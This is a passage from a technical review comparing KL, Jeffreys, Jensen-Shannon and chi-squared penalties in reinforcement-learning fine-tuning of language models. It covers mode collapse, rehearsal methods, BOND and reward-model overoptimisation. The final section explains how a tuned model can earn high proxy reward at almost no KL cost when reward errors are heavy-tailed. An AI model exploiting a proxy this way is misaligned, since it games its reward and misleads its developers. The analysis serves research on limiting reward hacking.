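| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |

The last row is realistic. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used β, so a gap of 0.1 is enough to produce it, and a reward model will rarely score two good essays more closely than that. Both penalties then concentrate the model on one answer, but forward KL does so much more gently. Under forward KL, the worse answer's probability falls roughly in proportion to the gap, while under reverse KL it falls exponentially. This difference is in the direction the intuition predicts, and the comparison is fair because the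 two penalties are equally strict for small changes at the same β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion about reverse KL from the same formula. It proves that the best model gives every response a nonzero probability if the base model does, and infers that the model cannot collapse. The proof is right, but it allows probabilities as small as 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and nobody will ever see a response that unlikely.

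When the rewards and the base probabilities both differ, β determines which answer the tuned model favours. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1, where the base model finds the better answer about 6.7 times less likely. Under reverse KL, the two answers end up equally likely only if β is 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. A larger β favours the answer the base model prefers, and a smaller β favours the better one. In their simulation, the preference switched between β values of 0.15 and 0.10, as the formula predicts. A developer who wants both answers therefore has to find a single value of β, which will be different for the next prompt.

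### Training collapses further than the best model would

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on a simple task. The prompt asked for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. They used several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

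Their theory of the optimum doesn't account for this much collapse. The optimal model would have kept the base model's odds of 1 versus 2, and it could never have preferred 2, as a minority of runs seem to have done. The training process must have added to the narrowing, probably through sampling noise. Whichever number comes up more often in a batch gets more reinforcement, which makes it more common in the next batch. A KL penalty opposes this, but only weakly at a β of 0.001 to 0.03.

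*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also blames the reward term. It argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that KL only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning to succeed. Its remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. The training software has to treat the divisor as a constant, since otherwise the average would equal the sum of all rewards and wouldn't depend on the model. Dividing this way cancels the advantage that common outcomes get from being sampled more often, so the model learns to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. The resulting update is the same as fitting a reward-proportional target by forward KL. The method's mass-covering behaviour therefore comes from how it uses the reward, and the KL penalty only has to keep the model near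 its base.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different change to the reward, which they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It works on each batch of responses:

1. Choose a threshold above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses, find the one that the base model considers most likely. Call it the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β ln(π0(z)/π0(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

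The extra term exactly offsets the base model's preference. Under reverse KL, the best model gives y a weight of π0(y)exp(reward/β), which is now π0(z)exp(r(z)/β) for every good response, so all of them become equally likely. The change in reward can be tiny. In the example with two proofs, the base model's odds are 50 to 1, so the rarer proof's reward increases by β × ln 50, which is 0.39 at β = 0.1 and 0.004 at β = 0.001. This derivation doesn't apply to forward KL, but the method also spread probability over the good responses in simulations with forward KL.

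On the task with two integers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still got the format right. MARA also gave a better trade-off between reward and variety than the ordinary penalty, with KL in either direction.

A second experiment tuned Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model. The evaluation drew ten answers to each test prompt, scored them with a different reward model, and estimated how many were distinct in substance.

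| Model | Score from the second reward model | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the score and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so the gain in variety is convincing only for the forward KL version. The average difference in meaning between answers, measured with an embedding model, did not improve. The experiment had no run with forward KL and unmodified rewards, so it does not isolate the effect of the KL direction.

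In a third test, on models that design drug molecules, MARA found about 4 percent more high-scoring molecules in each of two tasks, within the same limit of 10,000 evaluations. The molecules' chemical structures stayed about as varied.

MARA depends on an accurate reward. The bonus is larger for responses that are less likely under the base model, so a bizarre text that the reward model wrongly scores highly ends up as probable as the best ordinary answer. This removes the protection against overoptimisation for the responses that score well. The risk is much smaller when a program checks the answers.

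### Forward KL on the base model's own answers

The strongest evidence for the traditional view comes from *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), also an ICLR 2026 paper, which examines pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training with verifiable rewards often raises the success rate of single attempts but lowers pass@k, because the model stops producing solutions it used to find occasionally.

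The DPH-RL method first runs the base model eight times on each training prompt. In the main experiment, which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, the base model solved 2,248 prompts at least six times each. On those prompts, DPH-RL gives no reward and applies only a divergence penalty, calculated on stored correct responses from the base model. On the other 6,710 prompts, it uses only the reward.

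The table shows results on Bird (the training benchmark), Spider (another database benchmark) and six mathematics benchmarks unrelated to the training. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and the GRPO run had none either. For the α-divergences, α again runs from 0 (reverse KL) to 1 (forward KL). The first score column is for a single answer, the next two are for 16 attempts, and the mathematics average combines tests with 8 to 64 attempts.

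| Training | Source of penalised responses | Bird, 1 answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | Tuned model | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.2 | Base model | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.5 | Base model | 60.8 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
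| α = 0.8 | Base model | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL | Base model | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | Base model | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon preserved pass@16 much better than reverse KL on Spider, and kept the mathematics scores near the base model's. On Bird itself, forward and reverse KL scored about the same. None of these runs matched the base model's pass@16 on either database benchmark.

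Other models gave similar results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68.0 on seven multi-attempt tests with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen-Shannon, all above the base model's 65.4. On Bird, a 32-billion-parameter database model reached a pass@16 of 80.8 with forward KL and 81.9 with Jensen-Shannon, compared with 79.8 for its base and 79.2 with DAPO. Li, Zhou and colleagues also built a base model that wrote queries in five distinct styles. After training with reverse KL, the model wrote most of its 32 answers to a question in a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture.

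Small gaps in the table deserve little weight because the researchers trained three models for each method in the Llama database experiments and kept the one with the best pass@16 on Bird, which is also one of the reported scores.

### Is it the divergence or the rehearsal?

The reverse KL run differs from the forward KL run in more than its divergence. It never trained on responses from the base model, and it used the reward on all 8,958 prompts, including the mastered ones. Forward KL on stored responses is supervised fine-tuning on them. Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this version is a form of experience replay, an established technique in which a model keeps training on old data. Any benefit might therefore come from the replay rather than the divergence.

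The α-divergences help separate the two explanations because they used stored responses with the same penalty weight as forward KL, and all of them penalize small changes equally. At α = 0.2, the divergence is close to reverse KL, but training still includes rehearsal on stored responses. On mathematics, this run recovered 9.5 of the 12.5 points that separate reverse from forward KL, so rehearsal and the division of the prompts account for most of the gap. On Spider, it scored no better than reverse KL, and scores improved only as α increased.

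A simple calculation suggests why the choice of divergence would matter once rehearsal is in place. Suppose a stored response has fallen to a hundredth of its base probability. The penalty pushes that probability back up with a strength of −t × f′(t) times the penalty weight. If forward KL's push is 1, the push is 0.49 at α = 0.8, 0.18 at α = 0.5 and 0.08 at α = 0.2. It is 0.39 for Jensen-Shannon, which had a penalty weight 20 times as large. The Spider scores follow nearly the same order. So, as the textbooks claim, forward KL keeps pushing hard to restore answers that the model has almost lost, while divergences nearer to reverse KL push much less.

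The larger penalty weight also makes Jensen-Shannon look better. At a weight of 0.05, which makes it about as strict as the others for small changes, its pass@16 was 70.9 on Bird and 83.8 on Spider, slightly below forward KL on both. At 0.01, the penalty has little effect, so training is close to running DAPO on only the harder prompts. That run still scored 80.8 on Spider, four points more than DAPO on all the prompts, so some of the benefit comes from no longer rewarding the model on problems it can already solve.

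The amount of rehearsal matters at least as much as the choice of divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues varied the amount while keeping the Jensen-Shannon divergence. When they used all 8,958 prompts for both the reward and rehearsal, pass@16 rose from 72.4 to 76.6 on Bird, above the base model, and from 84.1 to 90.3 on Spider, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell from 62.8 to 57.4. When they rehearsed only the 692 prompts that the base model had solved in all eight attempts, with all eight responses stored, pass@16 was 73.5 on Bird and 87.2 on Spider, with little loss of accuracy.

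DPH-RL doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, because it meets the two conditions that the textbook account requires. On the mastered prompts, there is no reward and the stored responses are a fixed target. The model also can't simply match that target, because the reward on the other prompts is changing the same parameters.

### Forward KL without rehearsal

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found the opposite ranking on mathematics in an ablation. The ablation compared the two directions, using the k3 estimator, by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 problems with the method described earlier, which penalises each token for the divergence that follows it. All figures are pass@16. In the last two columns, the method subtracts the average divergence, so a response with less drift than average receives a bonus instead of a small penalty.

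| Benchmark | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL, average subtracted | Forward KL, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| AIME24 | 32.2 | 22.3 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| AIME25 | 11.8 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 10.5 |
| AMC23 | 79.2 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| MinervaMath | 48.0 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Reverse KL scored higher than forward KL on five of the six benchmarks, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* attributes to forward KL keeping the model's output more random than is useful for mathematics. But the comparison isn't robust. On MATH500, subtracting the average lowered reverse KL's score by 16.5 points, more than the 9.2-point gap between the two directions, and reversed the result. The AIME tests also have only 30 problems each.

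The more important difference from DPH-RL is that this method draws every response from the model it is tuning, including those used to calculate the forward KL penalty. If the model has stopped giving some answer, that answer never appears in the sample, so the penalty cannot make it more likely again. Forward KL can protect such answers only if training keeps sampling them from the base model. This difference in sampling may be why forward KL helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B and hurt Qwen3-1.7B-Base, though the two studies also differ in their models and in the form of the penalty.

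### When the reward gap is large

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied a more drastic failure, in which accuracy rises and then drops abruptly. It occurred in Qwen and Phi models under five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a Jensen-Shannon penalty. They attribute it to the loss of strategies, which they define as groups of responses whose probabilities training raises or lowers together. On MATH-500, these groups largely matched recognisably different ways of solving a problem.

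Huang and colleagues prove that a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty of fixed strength β cannot always prevent this concentration. For any limit below 100 percent, the best strategy's share will exceed it once its reward leads the second-best by a large enough multiple of β. Under forward KL, this happens because a strategy's optimal share is βπ0/(λ − r), where λ is larger than the best reward. If the best strategy leads by Δ, then λ − r is greater than Δ for all the others, so their combined share is less than β/Δ.

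The reward gap needed for one strategy to dominate depends strongly on the direction of the KL. Suppose the base model uses four strategies equally often, and three of them earn the same lower reward. The best one reaches a 99 percent share at a gap of 5.7β under reverse KL, but only at 75β under forward KL. If the best strategy succeeds 90 percent of the time and the others 80 percent, the gap is 0.1. At β = 0.01, the other three then have a combined share of 0.014 percent under reverse KL and 7 percent under forward KL. At β = 0.001, their combined share is below 1 percent under forward KL as well.

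This conclusion depends on giving every response that uses the same strategy the same reward. If training could separate correct from incorrect responses within each method, the equal-reward result would apply to the correct ones. Two equally common methods with success rates of 90 and 80 percent would then end up at about 53 and 47 percent as β approached zero, so the model would keep using both. Huang and colleagues assume that responses with the same strategy move together, at least over a limited number of training steps. Which of the two theories describes a given run may therefore depend on how quickly the model learns to distinguish correct from incorrect responses within a method.

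Their own remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with several solution methods for each problem and adds a term that stops any one method from growing much faster than the rest. It does not address the choice of divergence. They report gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models.

### Which parts of the intuition survive

Forward KL preserves more of the alternatives than reverse KL when a model has to imitate a fixed distribution and can't match it fully. This can happen when a model imitates a larger one, or when it rehearses the base model's answers while training on other problems. In rehearsal, the base model has to supply the responses, and the amount of rehearsal affects the result at least as much as the choice of divergence.

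In ordinary reward training, a forward KL penalty keeps more of the answers that score slightly below the best one than reverse KL does, unless β is tiny. It does not make answers with the same score more equally likely. Forward KL penalizes losing responses the base model already gives, but it barely penalizes making a rare response dominant, as the earlier example with β = 0.2 showed. A developer who chooses it for variety therefore gets weaker protection against rare responses that the reward overrates.

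## Do symmetric measures combine the advantages of both directions?

Reverse KL does little to stop a model from dropping answers that its base gives, and forward KL does little to stop a rare answer from becoming dominant. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two, so it is large in both cases. Jensen-Shannon is also symmetric (swapping the two models doesn't change its value), but it has an upper limit and responds much more weakly to extreme changes.

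### Unlimited and limited symmetry

Each response adds (π − π0) × ln(π/π0) to the Jeffreys divergence. The two factors always have the same sign, so no response can offset another. The table shows how much a single response contributes under each measure. For the two KL directions, it uses the forms in which no contribution is negative.

| Change in one response's probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jeffreys | Jensen-Shannon |
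|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one in a million to 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.035 |
| From 0.1 to one in a million | 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 0.035 |
| From 0.1 to one in a trillion | 0.10 | 2.43 | 2.53 | 0.035 |

Most of the Jeffreys total comes from reverse KL when the response becomes common and from forward KL when it disappears. The total is infinite if either model gives zero probability to a response the other can produce. Jensen-Shannon barely changes between the rows, because once a response's two probabilities differ by a large factor, it contributes about 0.35 times the larger one.

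A small Jeffreys divergence guarantees a small Jensen-Shannon divergence. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that Jensen-Shannon is at most a quarter of Jeffreys, and comparing the second derivatives of the functions that define the two divergences lowers this to an eighth. Jensen-Shannon gives no upper bound on Jeffreys, because Jeffreys can be infinite while Jensen-Shannon never exceeds about 0.69.

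Jensen-Shannon's upper limit also affects training. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two normal distributions of variance 1. When their means are 4 apart, moving one mean changes Jensen-Shannon at a rate of 0.069 per unit. At 8 apart, the rate is 0.0002 because the divergence has almost reached its maximum. The corresponding rates for Jeffreys are 8 and 16. A Jensen-Shannon penalty therefore hardly pulls back a model that has drifted far, while a Jeffreys penalty may pull so hard that training becomes unstable.

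Jensen-Shannon can also be unstable, because its upper limit applies only to the average. *DyJR* (2026), a method that penalises drift from correct answers saved earlier in training, notes that individual samples and their gradients have no such limit. If tuning makes a token 1,000 times more likely, that token adds 343 to the estimate whenever the base model produces it. When PPO became unstable with a Jensen-Shannon penalty in the reward, Wang and colleagues attributed the instability to the wide range of penalty values.

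### BOND: Jeffreys as a distance to a target

The best-known use of Jeffreys in tuning language models is BOND, a method from Google DeepMind. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, wanted a model whose single response would be as good as the best of N responses from the base. It works as follows:

1. Take the best-of-N distribution as the target. Its density ratio, as before, is about N × uᴺ⁻¹, where u is a response's reward rank among the base's responses. A reverse KL penalty would lead to the same distribution if the reward were ln u and β were 1/(N − 1).
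2. Minimise (1 − w) × KL(target‖π) + w × KL(π‖target). Setting w to ½ gives half the Jeffreys divergence.
3. For the first term, draw N responses from the base model, keep the best and fine-tune on it.
4. For the second term, draw a response from the model being tuned and estimate u by comparing its reward with those of several base responses. Then apply reinforcement learning with the reward and β from step 1.

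Sessa and colleagues tested w = 0, ½ and 1 on a summarisation task with T5, an older language model, and N = 8. They used 16 base responses per prompt to estimate u during training and 32 to measure both KL divergences every 500 steps. Only the model trained with w = ½ came close to the target in both directions. Its responses also ranked about as high by reward as those from w = 1, and well above those from w = 0. The pattern was the same for N = 4 and N = 16. They plotted these results as curves without listing final values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

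It is a little surprising that w = ½ did so well. Zhu and colleagues show that, under a reverse KL penalty, a model's penalised reward falls short of the best possible by exactly β × KL(π‖target). So w = 1 minimises the shortfall directly, and adding the other term should not help a perfectly trained model. The other term may help in practice because fine-tuning on good examples gives a less noisy gradient than reinforcement learning.

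Training a model to minimize its Jeffreys divergence from the best-of-8 target does not limit its drift from the base. At the start of training, the tuned model is identical to the base, so its drift is zero and its divergence from the target is 6.1. If training succeeds completely, the divergence from the target falls to zero and the drift from the base rises to 6.1.

The gap is much larger in the iterative version, which repeatedly imitates best-of-2 sampling from its own latest model. Each round's model has a Jeffreys divergence of 0.5 from the previous one, but ten perfect rounds amount to best-of-1,024 sampling, whose Jeffreys divergence from the original base is about 1,022. When Sessa and colleagues tuned Gemma 7B with J-BOND, a practical variant in which the reference model moves gradually, KL from the base rose steadily throughout training. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given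 KL than ordinary reinforcement learning with four different penalty strengths. But it also changed the reward and the reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Jeffreys divergence.

The sampling scheme also applies to drift. A Jeffreys penalty towards the base would need responses from both models, although a developer could generate the base's responses once and reuse them. The ablation also suggests that a developer should track both directions of KL, since training that reduces one can leave the other high. The evidence that a symmetric measure gives a better model applies less well to drift because it concerns a fixed target, as does Go and colleagues' finding that Jensen-Shannon balances alignment and variety.

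### Symmetric penalties towards the base

Zhu and colleagues use symmetric divergences to penalise drift. They study reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, mostly for simulated robots, where the policy that generated the data corresponds to the base model. They also swap the names of the two KL directions.

Symmetric penalties are awkward because they give no simple formula for the normalising constant λ. Under reverse KL, λ multiplies every density ratio by the same factor, so dividing by the total removes it. Under Jeffreys or Jensen-Shannon, changing λ also changes the ratios relative to one another. A valid λ always exists for Jensen-Shannon when the number of responses is finite, so the paper's appendix goes too far in suggesting that there is none.

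They solve this by expanding f as a series in powers of t − 1 and keeping the first few terms. With terms up to the fourth power, the density ratio has an explicit formula once λ is known. The practical algorithm keeps only the squared term in the penalty and replaces λ with an estimate of the average value. But whichever divergence one starts from, the squared term alone is chi-squared, which isn't symmetric. The symmetric divergence is used again only in the next step, when a neural network learns to imitate the resulting policy.

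The approximation is accurate for small changes. With five terms, its error for the Jeffreys divergence is below 0.0001 if every ratio stays within 20 percent of 1, but one ratio reaches 45 in the paper's main example of a symmetric penalty.

In that example, the base policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the rare action is better by 0.6. With β = 0.5, which matches the paper's figures, reverse KL raises the rare action's probability to 0.063, for an average value of 0.038, while Jensen-Shannon raises it to 0.905, for an average of 0.543. Keeping only the squared term of the Jensen-Shannon series gives a probability of 0.11.

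Zhu and colleagues count the 0.905 as a gain because the rare action is better and reverse KL stops the policy from using it. Someone setting a safety limit might instead see a behaviour that went from 2 percent to 90 percent because it scored well. At β = 0.5 the penalty never exceeds 0.35, while switching entirely to the rare action gains 0.59. Switching is therefore always better than staying at the base, and the penalty could not have prevented the change.

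The paper's appendix has an example with three actions, one of which is scored wrongly. Their base probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their true values are 1, 0.95 and −6, but the third is scored 2. The paper reports that the probability of this bad action is 0.072 under reverse KL, 0.519 under forward KL and 0.036 under a symmetric penalty. It labels that penalty Jensen-Shannon in the formula but attributes the result to Jeffreys in the discussion. Solving the problem again at β = 0.5 shows that 0.036 is the Jeffreys result. Jensen-Shannon gives the bad action a probability of 0.98, for a true average value of −5.9.

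The next table also shows each penalty with β again matched to reverse KL for small changes. This matching halves β for Jeffreys and quadruples it for Jensen-Shannon.

| Penalty | Rare good action, β = 0.5 | Rare good action, matched | Rare bad action, β = 0.5 | Rare bad action, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Jeffreys | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.16 |
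| Jensen-Shannon | 0.905 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Forward KL | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Most of the contrast between 0.063 and 0.905 disappears once the penalties are equally strong. With only two actions, reverse KL can also produce the 0.905 policy when β is about 0.098. Jeffreys does better in the second example because its penalty is stronger there too. Doubling β for reverse KL lowers the bad action's probability to 0.027, compared with 0.036 under Jeffreys, and gives a higher true average value, 0.79 compared with 0.73.

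With matched strictness, a Jeffreys penalty is the average of the two KL penalties, and, as expected, its results fall between theirs. It protects better than reverse KL against losing common answers, but less well against a rare answer whose reward is too high. Jensen-Shannon also falls between the two KL directions here, but it can be more permissive than either when the reward is large relative to β, as in the earlier three-answer example.

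On standard robot-control benchmarks, the Jensen-Shannon version of the algorithm was among the best methods on most tasks. Zhu and colleagues tuned its settings for each task but used published settings for the competing methods, which favours their own method. The results also provide little evidence about symmetric penalties on drift, because the penalty in these runs was chi-squared.

### Evidence from language models

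Few studies have tested symmetric measures directly on language models. The only test of Jeffreys as a penalty towards the base seems to be Wu and colleagues' simulation with ten possible responses. The clearest test of Jensen-Shannon is Wang and colleagues' f-DPO experiment, where it was almost indistinguishable from reverse KL in both accuracy and variety. DPH-RL's Jensen-Shannon variant did well, but it combined the penalty with rehearsal of the base model's answers.

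The form of the f-DPO loss may explain the near-tie. The loss depends on f′(t), where t is a response's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the base. For Jensen-Shannon, f′(t) is ln(2t/(1 + t)) in Wang and colleagues' scaling. When t is small, this is close to ln t + ln 2, and the ln 2 cancels between the preferred and rejected responses. If training makes both responses much less likely, as often happens, the loss is almost the same as for reverse KL. The two penalties differ mainly for responses that become more likely.

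Jeffreys also appears in ordinary training with a reverse KL penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best model's average reward exceeds the base's by exactly β times the Jeffreys divergence between them. In the best model, ln t = r/β − ln Z. The average of ln t over the tuned model's responses is the reverse KL, and its average over the base's responses is minus the forward KL. Subtracting the second average from the first gives Jeffreys on the left and the reward gain divided by β on the right.

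In the earlier example with β = 0.2, tuning with a reverse KL penalty raised the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 from 0.01 to 0.60. Dividing the reward gain of 0.59 by 0.2 gives a Jeffreys divergence of 2.95, of which 2.09 is reverse KL and the remaining 0.86 is forward KL. A developer could in principle find forward KL this way without sampling from the base again, but only if training had reached the best model. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on summarisation and safety, PPO, GRPO and DPO all earned well below the highest reward possible at their KL, so the subtraction would give the wrong forward KL for them.

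Jensen-Shannon divergence is used more often to measure drift than as a penalty. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) used it to compare Qwen2.5-32B, token by token, with two versions tuned by reinforcement learning, on the tuned models' answers to competition mathematics problems. The team chose it because it is symmetric, prevents a few extreme tokens from dominating the average, and stays finite when unlikely tokens have been cut from either distribution. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the version trained with DAPO and at more than 98 percent for the version trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe.

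The few positions that did change strongly affected accuracy. In one experiment, the base model wrote the answers, but tokens came from the tuned SimpleRL model where the divergence was high. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4 percent, raised accuracy from 8 percent to over 25 percent, which matched the tuned model. The reverse swap, with about 29 tokens from the base model, lowered the tuned model's accuracy to the base model's level.

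Jensen-Shannon is therefore good at locating changes in what a model usually writes, but much less sensitive to rare tokens becoming somewhat less rare. The team often counted a position as changed when its divergence exceeded 0.1. By the earlier two-outcome bound, a one-in-a-million token could rise to a probability of 26 percent without crossing that threshold.

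## Which measure best limits reward hacking?

Chi-squared has the strongest theoretical case. If a reward model is accurate on the base model's responses, chi-squared limits how wrong the reward model can be on the tuned model's responses. Reverse KL does this only if large errors are extremely rare. In experiments, chi-squared penalties have beaten well-tuned KL penalties only slightly. Their clearest practical advantage is that a badly chosen β does less harm.

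### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of paid human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's responses.

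The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of reverse KL from the initial model, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty weight. Under the first formula, the gold score returns to its starting level when KL reaches four times its value at the score's peak, compared with about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, where KL is about 10 nats.

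Two other findings by Gao and colleagues count against KL. First, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a given KL does not correspond to a fixed amount of overoptimisation. Second, adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

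*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. The curve's exact shape is less certain, because a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

Gao and colleagues had no clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

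σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget much above ln(pM) buys nothing and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) fitted the peak gold score with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. But ln M fitted that proxy almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. These results concern the height of the peak, which is weaker evidence about the KL at which it occurs. They also selected or reweighted samples from the base model without training it, so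 the rule for setting a budget still needs a test in real training.

### How heavy tails defeat KL

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy reward is V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. The best model under a reverse KL penalty of weight β multiplies each response's base probability by exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Since V and X are independent, true quality improves exactly as much as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β. Half of the KL comes from selecting for error, so the true gain at a given KL is √KL standard deviations instead of the √(2KL) a perfect proxy would give, but it never turns downward. True quality can fall only if the error is related to quality or has a different distribution.

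Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with heavy tails, where the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that a tuned model can then earn as much proxy reward as one likes, at a KL as close to zero as one likes. The construction is short:

1. Choose a high threshold, t, for the proxy reward.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor.
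3. Scale down all other responses to compensate.

The average proxy reward rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of responses now score above t. The KL is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P), where P is the base model's probability of scoring above t. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t increases.

The table uses c = 10 and a proxy reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the base model. The true-quality column assumes that quality is normally distributed and applies Mroueh's bound of √(2KL) standard deviations.

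| Threshold t | Base probability above t | Tuned probability above t | Proxy gain | Reverse KL | Largest gain in true quality | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 10⁸ |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.00000001 | 15 | 0.0000004 | 0.001 | 10¹¹ |

In the last row, the tuned model is almost indistinguishable from its base and its true quality is no better, but its proxy score is much higher. If the tail were exponential instead, the same construction would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats for a gain of 10, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues argue that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit.

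The last column shows that chi-squared would have ruled out this kind of hacking. But chi-squared bounds the change in average reward only if the reward's variance is finite. If the reward exceeded x with probability 1/x^1.5, the variance would be infinite, and with a threshold of 1 million the construction would gain 30 units of proxy reward at a chi-squared of 0.1. A cap on the maximum density ratio bounds the change as long as the mean is finite.

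But no cap can make such a proxy informative. Kwa and colleagues also consider a model that gives only responses scoring above a threshold, which earns the highest proxy reward that a cap on the density ratio allows. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the model's average true quality returns to the base model's as the threshold rises. The cap therefore limits how far the proxy can mislead, but loosening it, which raises the threshold, does not eventually bring better answers.

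The evidence so far suggests that real reward models do not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores on random token strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring texts found one that scored about 1.9 above average, but the chat model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A tuned model that produced that text 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and an average score about 0.02 higher.

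These tests covered only two models and a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they used the tail of the reward as a stand-in for the tail of its error. If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent, since the features that fool a proxy may also make a response worse. A reward between 0 and 1 from a program that checks answers has no tail, so the failure caused by heavy-tailed errors cannot occur there.

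### Why chi-squared limits the damage

The earlier limit on a reward model's error follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Let e(y) be the proxy's error on response y, and let ε be its root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. The tuned model's average error is the base model's average of t × |e|, so

average |e| under the tuned model ≤ √(average of t²) × √(average of e²) = √(1 + chi-squared) × ε

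with both averages on the right taken under the base model. The two sides are equal when |e| is proportional to t, which means that tuning has favoured responses in proportion to the proxy's error on them.

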